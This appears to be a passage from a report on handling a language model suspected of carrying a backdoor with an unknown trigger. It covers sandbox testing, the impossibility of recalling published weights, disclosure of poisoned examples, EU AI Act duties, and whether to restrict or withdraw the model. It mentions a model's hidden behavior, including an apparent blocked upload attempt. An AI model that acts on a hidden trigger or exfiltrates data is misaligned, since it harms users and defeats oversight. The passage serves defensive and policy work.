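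Staged use still makes sense if the company relaxes one restriction at a time and keeps full records. If the behavior appears just after the agent gets a new tool or a new group of customers, that change is a clue to the trigger. The company can also test some conditions before they occur, for instance by setting the clock forward in a sandbox and giving the agent all its tools with fake customer records.

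### Downloaded weights can't be recalled

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off for everyone. If the developer has published the weights, each user has a separate copy and chooses its harness and permissions. Syros and colleagues point out that attackers lose all control over a poisoned model once they publish it. An honest developer who discovers a backdoor after release has no control over the published copies either.

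After publishing a model's weights, a developer can delete the files from its repository, but people will still have their downloads, renamed copies and fine-tuned versions. An attacker will ignore any change to the license. Cornelißen counts more than three million downloads of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. That count doesn't show how many copies are in use, and Alibaba can't switch them off. A developer that suspects a hidden behavior therefore has a strong reason to find out whether the model has one before publishing the weights.

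After publication, the most useful remaining step is to warn users. A good warning names the affected versions, describes the behavior and recommends specific limits, such as blocking outgoing connections. It should also include the session records and settings so that others can check the finding. Check Point tested Cohere's interpretation within three days by replaying the recorded session.

The warning can't reveal a trigger that nobody knows, although it may encourage attackers to look for one. Poisoned training examples are riskier to publish because they contain the trigger, which someone could use to activate the backdoor in copies of the model that are still running. Auditors should therefore first share the examples privately with the developer and with researchers who can investigate.

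### What European law requires after such a finding

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. A company that only uses someone else's model doesn't have these duties.

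The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Providers that don't follow the code must show other adequate means of complying. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B took. The chairs who led the code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. Many companies that publish or fine-tune smaller models therefore don't have them, even if they know that a model has a backdoor.

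For a provider that has signed the code, finding a hidden behavior has three main consequences:

1. The provider must reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again before proceeding.
2. It must update its report on the model if the finding seriously undermines the reasons it gave for considering the model safe enough. Near misses and changes in the model's tendencies can be grounds for an update. The provider must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the updated report within five business days of confirming it.
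3. It must report a serious incident if the model has contributed to one, or if the provider has good reason to suspect that it has.

A provider must file its first incident report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Its final report must explain the cause, including the inputs that led to the behavior. A provider that doesn't know the trigger can say so in its earlier reports, but the code doesn't define when an incident counts as resolved if nobody ever finds the trigger.

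These deadlines apply only when harm has occurred or is suspected to have occurred. If a provider finds poisoned examples or an anomaly in the weights before anything has gone wrong, it has no incident to report. Cohere's blocked upload looks more like a near miss than a serious incident. The code can require a provider to update its report on the model after a near miss, but it sets no deadline beyond a "reasonable amount of time".

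None of the code's ten commitments specifically covers a known hidden behavior with an unknown trigger. The provider must define risk levels by the model's capabilities and may also include its tendencies. A backdoor often changes only the tendencies, so it may not move the model to a higher risk level. The provider must also leave a safety margin to account for tests that failed to reveal a model's capabilities or behavior. An unknown trigger is an extreme case of that problem, but the provider decides how large the margin should be.

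Developers set out these criteria in their own safety frameworks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The code requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It doesn't require a rule for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, so frameworks can differ on this case or omit it.

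The law is less clear about models that haven't been released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but Article 55 also refers to risks that stem from development. A developer that finds a hidden behavior in a model it uses only internally could argue that Article 55 doesn't apply yet. However, providers also agree under the code to decide whether development should continue.

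Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers of the most advanced models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though neither the Commission nor the developer can retrieve weights that have already been downloaded. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if those aren't enough.

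Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems fall under Article 73 instead of Article 55, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). But a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus has postponed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Until then, a company that builds a suspect model into such a system may have to rely mainly on its own judgment.

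The code gives some protection to outside auditors who find the behavior. If they follow the provider's disclosure procedure and meet the code's other conditions, the provider can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days. There are rare exceptions, such as when publication would substantially increase the risk, which might include publishing poisoned examples that contain a working trigger. A company that only uses the model can also report the problem, and providers must tell users about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents.

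### Restrict the model or withdraw it?

One argument for continuing to use the model under restrictions is that any replacement may have a backdoor too. No scan can rule this out, so the company could exchange a hidden behavior it knows about for one it doesn't. If it knows what the suspect model does when triggered, it can check for that behavior and keep the model away from tasks where the behavior would be harmful. Running the model on real work in a sandbox also gives the company a chance to catch a request that triggers the behavior. The code's principle that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk supports keeping low-harm uses, such as summaries that people check.

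On the other hand, a well-documented replacement is probably safer than a model that has already shown signs of a problem. Restrictions also tend to weaken over time, because people request extra permissions for urgent jobs and nobody removes them afterward. The people who would suffer from a leak or an outage often have no say in whether the company keeps the model. The code also includes the precautionary principle, particularly for cases where missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment, which fits an unknown trigger well. It doesn't specify how much uncertainty should lead to withdrawal.

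The case for withdrawing the model is much stronger when a good replacement is available. Coding harnesses increasingly use standard interfaces, so companies can often switch models without rebuilding everything around them. If another model does the job nearly as well, $B$ in the expected-loss calculation is small, and even a modest chance of serious harm justifies withdrawal. The case is also strong if the model could do irreversible damage, or if making it safe enough would require a person to check everything it does. After withdrawal, the company can still use the session records and an isolated copy of the model to look for the trigger.
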